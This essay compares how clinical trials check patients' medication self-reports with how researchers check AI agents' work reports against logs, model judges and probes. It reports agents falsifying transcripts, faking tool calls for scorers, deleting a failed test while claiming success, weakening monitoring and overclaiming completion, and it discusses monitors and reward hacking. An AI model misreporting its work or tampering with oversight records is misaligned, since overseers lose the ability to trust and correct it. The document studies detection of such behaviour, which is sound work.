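Researchers have caught agents falsifying entries in their own transcripts. The largest collection of such incidents, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, began the collection for a 2026 risk report. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its transcript or other logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

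The collection can't show how often agents erase evidence successfully, because it contains only cases that someone noticed and reported. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents. Similarly, without the hidden time stamps, staff in the Lung Health Study could have concluded from the canister weights that no one was emptying inhalers.

Agents sometimes interfere with the people or programs meant to check their work. Transluce looked for sessions in which an agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, and found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions and none in 3,671 of its own. In a case Transluce classed as overselling, an agent that was converting a set of tests to a new format deleted one it had failed to convert and reported the conversion as complete, much as a patient might empty an inhaler to appear to have used it. Someone who checked only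 the remaining tests would have found nothing missing, but the log showed the deletion.

### Rules for keeping the record

The Lung Health Study is strong evidence for recording the time of each event instead of relying on a total. Time stamps also make a false record harder to produce. Lam and Fresco point out that when a bottle's cap records each opening, a patient who wants to hide discarded tablets has to open the bottle at the right time every day. But an agent could write hundreds of plausible entries with little effort, so time stamps are good evidence of what it did only if it cannot write to the log.

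It is therefore more important to keep records where the observed party can't alter or delete them when observing agents than when observing patients. The tools to do this already exist. In the module-shadowing study, an outside monitor's history survived even when an agent deleted the evidence. No one has yet tested whether agents falsify less, or report more accurately, when they can't tamper with the record.

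The figures on clinic visits support checking at times that those being observed can't predict. For agents, this could mean auditing a random sample of real sessions or building tests from real work. Williams and colleagues have shown that models find such tests hard to recognise, but they haven't shown that the tests reveal more false reports than ordinary tests do. To find out, researchers could give agents the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, and compare the reports with the logs each time.

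Whether to disclose the monitor depends on the purpose of the record. Participants in the Lung Health Study rarely emptied their inhalers when they knew about the device, which is what a clinic would want. But people who know they are monitored may also take more medicine than usual, so a researcher studying unobserved behaviour has a reason to hide the monitor. No one has tested how an agent responds to being told that someone will compare its report with the log. Nayan and colleagues found that warning models about a grader made them refuse harmful requests more often, but that experiment did not involve reports of completed work.

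## Choosing ground truth and calculating the gap

To measure how far reports exceed the record, researchers first have to choose a ground truth, which is the record or combination of records they will treat as correct. Chapman and Chan (2025), in *Medication nonadherence*, argue that no instrument is a gold standard for every purpose, and that the best choice depends on which part of the patient's behaviour is being studied. Electronic monitors come closest to a gold standard for showing whether patients take their doses on schedule. Pharmacy claims may be better for showing whether patients start a new medicine at all, provided they can get it only from a community pharmacy.

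### One disease, many rates of non-adherence

Treatment for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common cancer in children, takes two to three years and ends with a long phase of tablets at home, mainly daily mercaptopurine. *Adherence to Oral Chemotherapy in Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia during Maintenance Therapy* (Zeng, Heneghan and Badawy, 2023) reviews 37 publications on whether patients take these tablets. Fourteen included both self-reports and an objective measure. In most of those, the objective measure showed more non-adherence, by 5% to 40%. But medical chart reviews and several laboratory measures showed about as much non-adherence as the self-reports, or less.

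The laboratory results depended heavily on the rule for calling a patient non-adherent. The body converts mercaptopurine into other substances, and researchers used the levels of these breakdown products in different ways:

| Rule for calling a patient non-adherent | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| No detectable breakdown products | 2–3% |
| Level in the lowest fifth or quarter | 10–15% |
| Level fell although the dose did not | 17% |
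| Statistical grouping of patients with low levels of two breakdown products | 21–53% |
| A single level below the therapeutic range | 58–67% |

These figures come from different groups of patients, so some of the variation may be real. But the rules also detect different things. A patient with no detectable breakdown products has probably taken nothing for some time, whereas a single low level could result from a few missed doses.

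The type of sample also affected the results. Patients take methotrexate, another of the drugs, once a week. Tests of serum, the liquid part of the blood, detected no methotrexate in 29% of patients, while tests of blood cells detected none in 5–6%. Methotrexate disappears from serum soon after a dose but builds up in blood cells, so a serum test could find no drug in a patient who took last week's tablet.

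Self-reports varied just as widely. In one study, a questionnaire classed 43% of patients as non-adherent when parents answered and 73% when adolescents did. A rating scale gave 10% for parents and 12% for adolescents. Adolescents would seem to greatly exaggerate their lapses if we compared the 73% with the 2–3% who had no detectable breakdown products, but to hide most of them if we compared the 12% with the 58–67% who had a low level.

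One way to choose between measures is to see which best predicts patients' health. Zeng and colleagues favour electronic caps with a 95% cut-off, because patients whose adherence was below 90% or 95% were 2.7 to 3.9 times as likely to relapse. Two studies that counted only undetectable levels found no link with relapse or event-free survival.

A link with health doesn't prove that an instrument records doses accurately. Chapman and Chan cite research in which people who took a placebo as directed had lower odds of dying than people who didn't, and the difference was almost the same for a real medicine. A measure can therefore predict health partly because it identifies people who look after themselves in other ways. A cut-off based on relapse also can't show whether a report was true. A parent who says that a child takes "nearly all" the tablets is right if the child takes 93% of them, even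 though the child falls below the cut-off.

### When the standard is wrong

Errors in the ground truth can make honest reports look false. Suppose 40 of 100 patients miss doses and all 40 admit it, while the other 60 truthfully say they don't. A pill count used to check these answers detects only 20 of the 40, because the others threw away their leftover tablets. The count therefore classes 80 patients as adherent, but 20 of them said they had missed doses. The specificity of the self-reports appears to be 60 out of 80, or 75%, although every answer was true.

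Real pill counts can be even less reliable. *Design, Characteristics, and Implementation of the Financial Support for Low-Income Patients* cites a study in which 32% to 48% of the patients whom pill counts classed as adherent had drug levels that suggested poor adherence. Faulty benchmark tasks, like those in tau-Bench Airline, similarly make agents' truthful reports look false.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews methods for evaluating a medical test when no perfect standard exists. If researchers know how often their standard is wrong, they can correct for its errors with algebra. Otherwise, they usually combine several imperfect measures.

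### Combining imperfect records

At a public HIV clinic, researchers combined electronic caps, pill counts and interviews into one composite score for 108 patients. Mean adherence was 63% by cap, 83% by pill count, 93% by interview and 76% by the composite. For every 10% rise in the composite score, the odds that a patient's virus became undetectable within six months of starting treatment rose by 26%, compared with 13% for the cap and 10% for the pill count. The estimate for interviews was 35%, but it was too imprecise to rule out no relationship.

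A composite can also be a rule instead of an average. *Adherence to Anti-Malarial Treatment in Malaria Endemic Areas of Bangladesh* combines patients' answers with a check for leftover pills:

- Patients with leftover pills were "definitely nonadherent", whatever they said.
- Patients with no leftover pills who admitted not completing the course as prescribed were "probably nonadherent".
- Patients with no leftover pills who said they had taken every dose on time were only "probably adherent".

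These labels reflect how much each piece of evidence can prove. A leftover pill shows the patient did not finish the course, but a missing pill doesn't show the patient swallowed it. Similarly, if a complete log has no record of an agent opening a file, the agent's claim to have read it is false. If the log shows that the agent opened the file, the claim is only probably true.

Two measures can also disagree, so researchers have to decide in advance how to handle disagreements. *Is it possible to diagnose therapeutic adherence in mild cognitive impairment* compares two short questionnaires with a pill count that classed 67 patients as non-adherent. One questionnaire identified 39 of the 67 and the other 42. Only 24 were non-adherent on both questionnaires. The paper reports that 54 were non-adherent on at least one, although its other figures imply 57. Requiring both questionnaires to agree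 therefore detected about a third of the 67 patients, and accepting either detected about four fifths.

Both questionnaires also produced many apparent false alarms. They classed 37.7% and 43.5% of all patients as non-adherent, while pill counts classed 22.5% as non-adherent. Since pill counts usually overstate use, some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

Combining measures reduces errors that differ between measures, but not errors they share. *Comparing self-reported medication adherence measures with hair antiretroviral concentration* uses two composites built entirely from three self-reports. One is their average, and the other counts adherence as optimal only if all three answers are perfect. Someone who hides missed doses when answering one question will probably hide them when answering the other two, so neither composite can correct for concealment.

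Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also warn against including the test under evaluation in the standard, because the test is then partly compared with itself. The HIV clinic's composite may be a good measure of adherence, but it can't fairly test the interviews, since they are part of it.

A more elaborate method, latent class analysis, treats the truth as unknown. It uses the pattern of agreement among several measures to estimate how common non-adherence is and how often each measure is wrong. The simplest version assumes that the measures' errors are independent. If a woman throws away her tablets and tells the interviewer that she took them, the pill count and the interview are both wrong, but the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are accurate. In VOICE, for example, the interviews and the returned products agreed closely, but the blood tests contradicted both.

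More complex versions allow for linked errors, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that different versions can fit the same data well and still give different error rates. For agents, it is safer to choose records whose errors are unlikely to be linked, such as a scaffold's log and a copy of the database. An agent's commentary, its closing message and a subagent's summary may all contain the same mistake.

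Some researchers save effort by re-examining only the cases where two measures disagree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say experts generally advise against this because it gives biased results. If both measures are wrong about a case in the same way, no one looks at it again. An audit of agents should therefore include some runs where the report and the record appeared to match.

### Matching the record to the claim

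Even an accurate record can test a claim only if it covers the same act over the same period. Agot and colleagues applied this rule in the FEM-PrEP trial by choosing a separate drug threshold for each of their four measures. They used tenofovir in plasma for claims about the past week, and added the longer-lasting tenofovir diphosphate in blood cells for claims covering four weeks.

| Claim | Drug level required | Reasoning |
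|---|---|---|
| Pills on at least 6 of the past 7 days | Plasma: 10 ng/mL | She must have taken a pill in the past day or two |
| At least one pill in the past 7 days | Plasma: 0.25 ng/mL | Even one pill should leave a trace |
| Pill count: no more than 1 day missed in about four weeks | Plasma: 10 ng/mL; cells: 100,000 fmol/mL | Plasma shows recent use, and cells show consistent use earlier in the period |
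| "Usually" or "always" took pills in the past 4 weeks | The same two levels | The researchers took this to mean at least five pills a week |

Agot and colleagues also left out a visit if the woman had not received enough pills to last until then, because she could not have followed the instructions. They left out visits less than ten days after the previous one, because drug from before that previous visit could still have been in the woman's cells.

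Most of these thresholds are lenient, because a woman could reach them without having done what she claimed. For example, a woman who took a single pill the night before her visit could have 10 ng/mL in her plasma, and the test would support a claim that she had taken pills on six days. The threshold for a single pill, however, could be too strict. With a half-life of nine hours, a level of 10 ng/mL falls to 0.25 ng/mL in about two days, so a woman who took her only pill five or six days before the visit might fail the test even though she had told the truth.

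Likewise, if an agent says it did something, the log should contain that action. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe, an agent said it had created a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for review. The log contained eleven commands for inspecting an automated test run, but none that created a pull request. Other agents gave totals that no one could check, such as "modified 39 files", when their logs contained only a handful of edits.

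Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used simple rules to settle 45.2% of the claims in their collection. If a claim named a file or command, a program looked for the first log entry that contained the name. If the agent said it had not done something, the program accepted the claim when no entry touched the named file. As described, these rules don't always check what the agent did to the file. "I updated the config" could match an entry in which the agent only read the file. The same entry could make "I did not modify the config" fail, even though it was true.

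A claim about an outcome must be checked against evidence collected after the agent's last relevant change. Suppose an agent runs the tests, sees them pass, edits the code again and reports "All tests pass." The log contains a successful test run, but on an earlier version of the code. To check the claim, someone has to run the tests on the final version.

The end state doesn't show who produced it. In the telecom tasks that Advani studied, the simulated customer could also change the phone's settings, so a working phone doesn't prove that the agent fixed it. To check an agent's claim that it did, a researcher needs both the end state and the log.

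Checking an agent's claim that it didn't do something requires a log of the whole session, including what its scripts and subagents did, because the end state may not show a change that the agent later undid.

### Calculating the gap

Once each claim has a matching record, researchers can summarise the gap in several ways. When both measures are percentages, the simplest is the mean difference:

mean difference = average of (reported adherence − recorded adherence)

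Many studies also give the correlation between the two. For reports x and records y, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The invented example below shows how each can mislead. It gives the recorded adherence of four patients and two possible sets of reports.

| Patient | Record | Reports, set A | Reports, set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
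| 3 | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| **Mean** | **65%** | **85%** | **65%** |

In set A, the correlation is 1 despite the 20-point overstatement, because the formula subtracts each measure's mean and so removes any error that is the same for everyone. In set B, the mean difference is zero because the errors cancel out. But the patients who took the most tablets reported taking the fewest, and the correlation is −1. The average size of the error, ignoring its direction, is 20 points in both sets.

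The same problem occurs in real studies. Among those Shi and colleagues pooled, one with a five-point gap had a correlation of 0.32, and one with a nine-point gap had a correlation of 0.55.

For yes-or-no answers, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose 75% of people say they took their tablets, the record shows that 50% did, and 65% of the answers match the record. If the answers were unrelated to the record, 50% would still match by chance (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5), so kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

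Kappa treats errors in both directions alike, so it can hide the fact that most errors run in one direction. For the VOICE interviews, kappa is about 0.03, barely better than chance, even though blood tests confirmed the reports of all 11 women who said they had taken no tablets.

An agent's report usually contains several claims, so researchers can calculate the share of them that the record fails to support:

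share unsupported = unsupported claims ÷ claims checked

The share of positive reports that are false is one minus the positive predictive value, which is also how Agot and colleagues define misreporting. The measured gap depends on how researchers treat unclear cases. Advani used phrase lists to sort 1,730 failed runs and classed 616 as false successes and 361 as ambiguous. False successes make up 36% of the failed runs if none of the ambiguous runs are counted and 56% if all of them are.

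The share of unsupported claims doesn't measure what an agent left out. For that, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define omission as

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report mentions ÷ all logged actions)

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions. It reports that it edited a file, ran the tests and updated the documentation, but the log shows no change to the documentation. One of the three claims is unsupported (33%), and the report mentions only two of the 20 actions, so it omits 90% of them. If the agent had reported only the edit, no claim would be unsupported, but the omission rate would rise to 95%.

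Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich match each claim to at most one action. "I read all 12 files" therefore counts as mentioning one action, which makes the omission rate higher than a reader would judge it. The formula also gives every action the same weight. Only 0.3% of the 355,942 actions in their collection matched a pattern for commands that can't easily be undone, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. If agents had left all of these out of their reports, the omission rate across the collection could have risen by at most 0.3 percentage points. A separate omission rate for such commands would be more useful to someone worried about damage.

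### Checking model judges

A model judge, like an assay, needs to be calibrated against cases where the answer is known.

Advani tested five judges on customer-service runs whose outcomes a program had already determined. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence rating, which Advani combined into a suspicion score. One summary of these scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

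The best result, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. With the message included, it scored 0.576. Four of the five judges did better without the message, which suggests that the agents' confident wording misled them. But the differences were small, and the comparison used only about 200 runs. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a checklist left its score at 0.576, while the full task specification raised it to 0.632.

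Advani recommends using his word-and-phrase program, which had an AUROC of 0.83, to choose runs for human review. He reports that if people reviewed the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes using the program's ranking and only 13% using the best judge's. That comparison exaggerates the program's advantage because false successes were much rarer among the runs it ranked. The published figures imply that they made up about 7% of those runs, compared with about 45% of the runs the judge ranked. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs. It is fairer to compare the program's AUROC of 0.83 with the judge's 0.64, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

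The program needs calibration too. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to 0.67, and a simpler version scored 0.70. When he rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20–25% of verdicts changed for both the program and the judges.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a judge for claims that their matching rules could not settle. To check the judge, they drew 99 of these claims, and a human coder who had not seen its verdicts decided whether the log supported each one.

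| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder: supported** | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| **Coder: unsupported** | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| **Total** | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The judge found 67% of the claims supported and the coder 36%. They agreed on 55 claims (56%), but chance would produce 45% agreement, so kappa was only 0.185. Most of the errors were in one direction, with the judge accepting 37 claims that the coder rejected and rejecting only seven that the coder accepted.

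In the same study, a language model also extracted agents' plans from their messages, and this extraction passed its check. The coder found 138 of the 171 planned steps the model listed (81%) in the text. A model can therefore be reliable at finding what an agent wrote but not at deciding whether it was true.

### Correcting a judge's errors

A table like this can also be used to correct a judge's results. Across the whole collection, the rules and the judge together found 35.3% of claims unsupported. In the hand-coded sample, the coder agreed with 26 of the judge's 33 "unsupported" verdicts, but also rejected 37 of the 66 claims that the judge had accepted. If the same error rates applied to the whole collection, the corrected share would be

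0.353 × 26/33 + 0.647 × 37/66 = 0.278 + 0.363 = 0.641

or about 64%.

The right calculation depends on how the researchers chose the sample. A common formula for correcting an imperfect test uses its sensitivity and specificity:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If an unsupported claim counts as the positive finding, the table gives a sensitivity of 26/63 and a specificity of 29/36, and the formula gives 73%. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich chose the 99 claims according to the judge's verdicts. The sample can therefore show how often each verdict was wrong, but it gives a biased estimate of the share of unsupported claims the judge catches. The calculation that gives 64% avoids this problem.

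The 64% is still only an illustration. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich make no such correction and draw no inference from the 35.3%. With a sample of 99, chance alone could put the corrected figure between about 55% and 73%. The sample also included only claims that the judge had decided, whereas the 35.3% also includes claims settled by the rules, and the rules may have made fewer mistakes than the judge.

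The human coding is also an imperfect standard. In an earlier round, the coder could mark a claim "partially" supported and did so for 77% of the same claims. At least 40 of the 63 claims later marked unsupported must therefore have first been marked partial. A different instruction to the coder could have produced a much lower rate.

### Giving the judge less to decide

Smyth and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty in OverclaimBench by giving the judge a narrower task. A program had already listed the files the agent touched, so the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, only had to decide what the agent had reported about the scope of the review. It did not receive the transcript.

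Smyth and colleagues also tested the planted defects before using them. A model given only the relevant files had to find each defect, and had to stop reporting it once the researchers had repaired it. When the evidence was spread over several files, the model also had to find nothing if any of those files was missing. Without this last check, an agent could have found a defect without reading all the lines the researchers had listed as necessary.

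A fixed program gives the same answer every time, but that answer is only as good as the program's rule, in this case the lenient rule of one line per file. The judge can also misread a report, for instance by taking "I reviewed the repository" as a claim to have read every file. People can check for such mistakes fairly easily, because they only need to read a short report and a list of files rather than a log with hundreds of entries.

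## What a discrepancy does and does not show

A disagreement between a report and a record doesn't alone show which of them is wrong, or whether the patient or agent knew that the report was false. Both can be right if they measure different things. The table lists five possible causes and the further evidence that would help tell them apart.

| Cause | Example with a patient | Example with an agent | Evidence that would point to it |
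|---|---|---|---|
| Different definitions | A patient calls her adherence poor, but the test detects even occasional use | An agent says it "reviewed" a file that it only searched for keywords | The mismatch disappears when both sides use the same definition and period |
| Faulty record | The patient's body absorbed little of the drug | The log of a subagent's work is missing | A second record with different weaknesses supports the report |
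| Forgetting or lost context | A patient doesn't remember a dose missed three weeks ago | The scaffold has dropped early tool results from the model's context | The report becomes accurate when someone restores the missing information |
| Assumption stated as fact | A father assumes that an older child gave the dose | An agent says the tests pass because its change looks correct | The patient or agent never had any evidence on the point |
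| Knowing misreport | A patient throws tablets away and says she took them | An agent notes that a step failed, then reports that it succeeded | The patient or agent had the correct information at the time and took steps to hide it, or later admits the misreport |

*Might ART Adherence Estimates Be Improved by Combining Biomarker and Self-Report Data?*, a study of 560 people taking HIV drugs in eastern Zimbabwe, contains a probable example of different definitions. Of the 32 people who described their adherence as poor, 29 (91%) had at least one of the drugs in their blood. Someone who misses many doses can still have some drug in the blood, so their reports may have been accurate. The test also found drugs in 93% of the people who reported good adherence, so it was no better at checking their claims.

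Lost context and unfounded assumptions are easier to tell apart in agents than in people. A scaffold can store the exact text it sent to the model just before the report, and a researcher can search that text for the relevant tool result. If the result appeared earlier in the session but is missing from that text, the agent had lost it. If there was never a result, the agent made an assumption. If the text contains a result that contradicts the report, neither explanation fits, though the model may still have overlooked the result.

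One of Transluce's cases comes close to a knowing misreport. The agent that deleted a test instead of converting it wrote in its reasoning, "There's one test that I removed." Immediately afterward, it wrote a summary for the user that listed the integration tests as converted. The agent clearly still had the information. But it had also written that most of the core functionality remained intact, so it may have left out the deletion as a minor detail. The transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

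### Participants' explanations of their own results

After VOICE ended, researchers asked some of its participants to explain the gap between their answers and their blood tests. *Disclosure of pharmacokinetic drug results to understand nonadherence* (Van Der Straten, Montgomery and colleagues, 2015) describes this follow-up study, called VOICE-D. The researchers selected 127 women according to how often their stored blood samples contained the drug. It was in none of the samples from 79 women, up to 74% of the samples from 28, and at least 75% of the samples from 20. *Stated product formulation preferences for HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis among women* (Luecke, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) adds that the individual interviews took place in private with staff who had not worked on the trial.

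According to the Microbicide Trials Network's *Sub-study of VOICE sheds light on trial’s results and women’s poor adherence* (2014), 41% of women without detectable drug reacted with surprise when told their results, 37% with disbelief and 10% with acceptance. Some accepted the results later in the conversation, and others never did.

The women's explanations revealed differences that the blood tests could not show. Some had never started the product, some had started and then stopped, and others had used it in their own way, for example only around clinic visits. One woman said she had poured unused gel into the toilet and given some to a friend.

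The clearest evidence of changed accounts comes from 44 women whom Musara and colleagues interviewed before and after showing them their blood test results. Thirty-six reported high adherence in the first interview and admitted non-use in the second. Three reported high adherence both times, contrary to their tests, and the other five gave consistent accounts in both interviews that matched their tests.

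Leaving the trial can't explain this change, because both interviews took place after the women had left. But the trial's results had become public by the second interview, so the women may have known that low use was common. The study also had no comparison group of women who were interviewed again without seeing their own results. Seeing their own results probably prompted many of the women's admissions, but the study can't show how many.

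An admission made after seeing a blood result is also poor evidence that the result is right, since some women may have just given up arguing. One woman in a tablet group insisted that her tests were wrong, saying she had taken pills before each visit so that the drug would show up. She was admitting that she had tried to mislead the staff, but her account conflicts with the tests, which should have detected a pill taken shortly before a visit.

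Some accounts changed without any blood results. *Women's Experiences with Oral and Vaginal Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis* (van der Straten, Stadler and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 102 participants in Johannesburg during VOICE. Few admitted lasting non-use, although nearly all knew or had heard of other participants who did not use the products daily. Among 60 women tested at the same site, 53% had no drug in any sample.

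The researchers interviewed 21 of the 102 women two to four times over a year, and several of these women became more open. One, whom the researchers call Thandi, said at first that she sometimes forgot her tablets and took them late. By her third interview she was bored with the tablets but said she still took them, partly because she knew staff tested her blood. In her last interview she said she had not taken them for some time. If she stopped after the third interview, all these accounts could be true.

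### Reconciling records with the participant

In MTN-017, a trial of HIV-prevention tablets and a rectal gel, counsellors asked participants to explain discrepancies while the trial was still running. *High levels of adherence to a rectal microbicide gel* (Carballo-Diéguez, Balán et al., 2017) describes how they did this with 187 men who have sex with men and transgender women in four countries. Participants reported their doses by daily text message and returned unused products to the clinic. At each visit, a counsellor showed them the totals from both sources, explained that differences were to be expected, and asked which total was closer to the truth and why.

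For the daily tablets, the texts indicated an average of 46.4 doses over eight weeks, while the count of returned products indicated 51.1. Participants usually thought the product count was more accurate, often for mundane reasons. For example, staff in New York might prepare a summary of the texts on a Friday for an interview in Thailand on Monday, so the summary would lack the latest messages. Sometimes the texts were more accurate, such as when a participant had dropped an applicator and the product count treated it as used.

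The counsellors also discussed blood results with participants. During the daily regimens, 76 of 744 tests detected no drug. In 43 of these cases, the participant had already reported not using the product recently, so the report and the test agreed. In the other 33, the participant had reported recent use. The tests detected the drug in 663 of the 696 cases (95%) where participants reported recent use, compared with 33% in VOICE.

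Of the 33 contradictions, 27 involved the gel, which produces much lower drug levels in the blood than the tablets do. Many of the contradictions may therefore reflect the limits of the test. One participant said he often went to the toilet within 15 minutes of inserting the gel and noticed some of it coming out. Another suggested that his gastritis medicine had interfered, but had no evidence for this. Carballo-Diéguez and colleagues did not lower anyone's adherence score because of a negative test, since the test couldn't show how many doses the person had missed.

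They acknowledge that they could not rule out deceit. If a participant had sent false texts, taken one dose just before the visit and thrown away the rest, the texts, product count and blood test would all have agreed. They believe this happened rarely or never, because the recorded conversations were open and collaborative. That openness is weak evidence, since most of the FEM-PrEP women who were asked also said they felt comfortable reporting missed pills.

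### Admitted overreporting

Researchers have also asked participants whether they overreported. The first three rows of the table below come from Agot and colleagues. The fourth comes from *The science of being a study participant* (2015), a follow-up with former FEM-PrEP participants in Kenya and South Africa. The last comes from *Perspectives of US women participating in a candidate PrEP study* (Amico, Ramirez and colleagues, 2019).

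| Group | How and when researchers asked | Admitted overreporting |
|---|---|---|
| FEM-PrEP, women who had caught HIV | Interviews in the weeks after diagnosis | 2 of 54 (4%) |
| FEM-PrEP, women without HIV | Interviews during the trial | 3 of 63 (5%) |
| FEM-PrEP, women without HIV | Exit interviews after the decision to stop early | 10 of 54 (19%) |
| FEM-PrEP, former participants | Computer questionnaire, many months after the trial | 70 of 224 (31%) |
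| US trial of four drug regimens | Computer questionnaire after 48 weeks | 28 of 130 (about 21%) |

The FEM-PrEP figures are higher where the women had less to lose, though the groups and methods also differ. Of the 70 women who admitted overreporting in the follow-up, 48 said their main reason for overreporting was that they believed non-adherence would lead to "trial termination". More women (78) admitted throwing away unused pills than admitted overreporting.

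The 31% is probably still too low. Many women in the follow-up maintained that they had not overreported, although drug levels in the trial had supported fewer than half of the reports. Agot and colleagues believe that women overstated their adherence in the confidential interviews as well as the questionnaires.

In the US trial, 17 women said they had deliberately overreported some of the time, 7 most of the time and 4 all of the time, while 98 said they never had. Amico and colleagues did not compare these answers with drug levels, so no one can tell how many of the 98 answered accurately. Their analysis also leaves out 30 women who had stopped taking the drugs for good.

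These admissions show that some participants knowingly misreported, but not how many, because those who hid missed doses may also not admit to hiding them.

### The dispute over "deception"

*Misreporting of product adherence in the MTN-003/VOICE Trial for HIV prevention* (Montgomery, Mensch and colleagues, 2017) refers to participants' "dishonesty" and calls lying a universal human characteristic. The clinical researchers can draw on participants' own explanations, but researchers who study AI agents have no equally direct evidence of intent, and they disagree about whether to use such language.

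Guo and colleagues use the term "agentic upward deception" for an agent that meets an obstacle, conceals its failure and takes unrequested actions without reporting them. Their experiments partly support calling this deception, because evidence of the broken tool or missing file was usually in the agent's context. Some agents also invented documents, which is hard to describe as a slip in summarising.

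Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, reuse Guo and colleagues' tasks but reject the word "deception". They argue that it implies an intention, which no one can infer from an agent's actions alone. They instead use the term "completion unfaithfulness" for cases where the agent reports completing the task as required but the log doesn't support that claim. For example, an agent that uses a substitute source is unfaithful unless it discloses the substitution.

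Smyth and colleagues also leave intent out of their definition of overclaiming. They distinguish their work from studies of strategic deception, in which researchers give a model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal. OverclaimBench gives the agent no such motive, so the agent's false claims are weaker evidence of a plan to mislead.

The choice of word makes little difference to the counts, since an invented document presented as the real one is a failure either way. It matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent that lost track of its work should report more accurately if it has a better record to consult, but one that misreports because false claims succeed may do so most where no one can check.

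The neutral definitions are easier to defend for most published cases, because the studies measured statements and actions. Stronger language requires evidence that the agent acted to influence what an observer would see. Smyth and colleagues cite one such incident, which METR investigated. Agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts tried out ways to tamper with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

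### Whether models register the gap

Follow-up questions can show whether an agent can give the correct account. In the CTXGAP study, agents answered most questions about facts missing from their reports, so the information was usually still available to them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) examined real sessions from *SWE-chat* in which agents admitted that an earlier report was wrong. The most common problem was overstated success. Others included misreported observations and claims that cited the wrong evidence. Dealing with such a report took an average of 4.3 further user messages and about 13 minutes.

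An agent's admission that its report was wrong is weaker evidence that it knew this when reporting than the same admission from a participant. The agent may have found the mistake only when it looked again, or it may have agreed because the user objected. A participant who says she threw her tablets away is describing something she did, and she could have known when she made her report that it was inconsistent with what she had done.

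Xu, Song and colleagues looked for signs of the gap in the internal activity of three small open-weight models. They recorded this activity during 3,210 runs, 940 of which ended in an unfaithful report, and trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from it which runs would be unfaithful. The probe used the activity at the first step, over the last few steps before the report, and when the model was about to write the report.

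On tasks outside its training set, the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the three models, where guessing would score 0.5. The best of the model judges that read the agents' answers or logs scored between 0.83 and 0.84. The probe's risk estimates were already higher in unfaithful runs before the agent wrote its report.

The probe result doesn't establish that the models knew their reports would be false. Every unfaithful run came from a task that the agent could not complete as asked, while many of the faithful runs came from tasks that it could. The probe may therefore partly detect whether a task can be completed as asked. It also performed worse without the model's state at the first step, before any tool had failed, which suggests that it relies partly on the kind of task. A stricter test would compare unfaithful reports only with honest reports of failure on the same tasks.

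Xu, Song and colleagues also used the probe to prompt corrections. When the estimated risk was high, they instructed the agent to check whether its evidence supported its progress and whether any tool had failed. Sometimes the agent also had to check and revise its report before finishing. The table shows the share of unfaithful runs under three versions of the original instructions.

| Model | Original instructions | Without correction | With correction |
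|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B-it | Don't give up easily | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B-it | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B-it | Report failures and limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up easily | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Report failures and limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The correction reduced the rate by about 41 percentage points on average. The agents could therefore often report accurately from the information they already had, so lost context is an unlikely explanation for most of these cases. But the instruction may have led them to notice a problem they had overlooked. As in VOICE-D, a better account after a prompt doesn't show what the agent or participant had in mind before it. The study also did not measure how often a correction led an agent to deny work it had completed.

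Evidence from OverclaimBench also counts against the explanation that agents misreport mainly because they can't keep track of their work. If that were so, more capable models should misreport less often. Smyth and colleagues found no such pattern among incomplete reviews within the Claude or GPT models, though they compared only three models from each family.

### The training explanation

Smyth and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may reward the appearance of success. If the grader sees a convincing summary but can't tell whether the agent did the work, a false claim of completion may score higher than an honest account of a partial review, in which case training would discourage the agent from disclosing what it left undone.

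An invented example shows when this would happen. Suppose an honest report of partial work earns 0.4 points, and a false claim of completion earns 1 point if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader catches it. The false claim earns more on average if the grader catches it less than 60% of the time. Finishing the work would also earn 1 point, but on a long task that takes far more effort than claiming to have finished.

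Graders also often give one score to a whole run. Training can then make every part of a high-scoring run more likely, including a false sentence the grader missed. Giving the grader the full log would help it catch such sentences, and scoring each step separately would let it penalise them without penalising the rest of the work.

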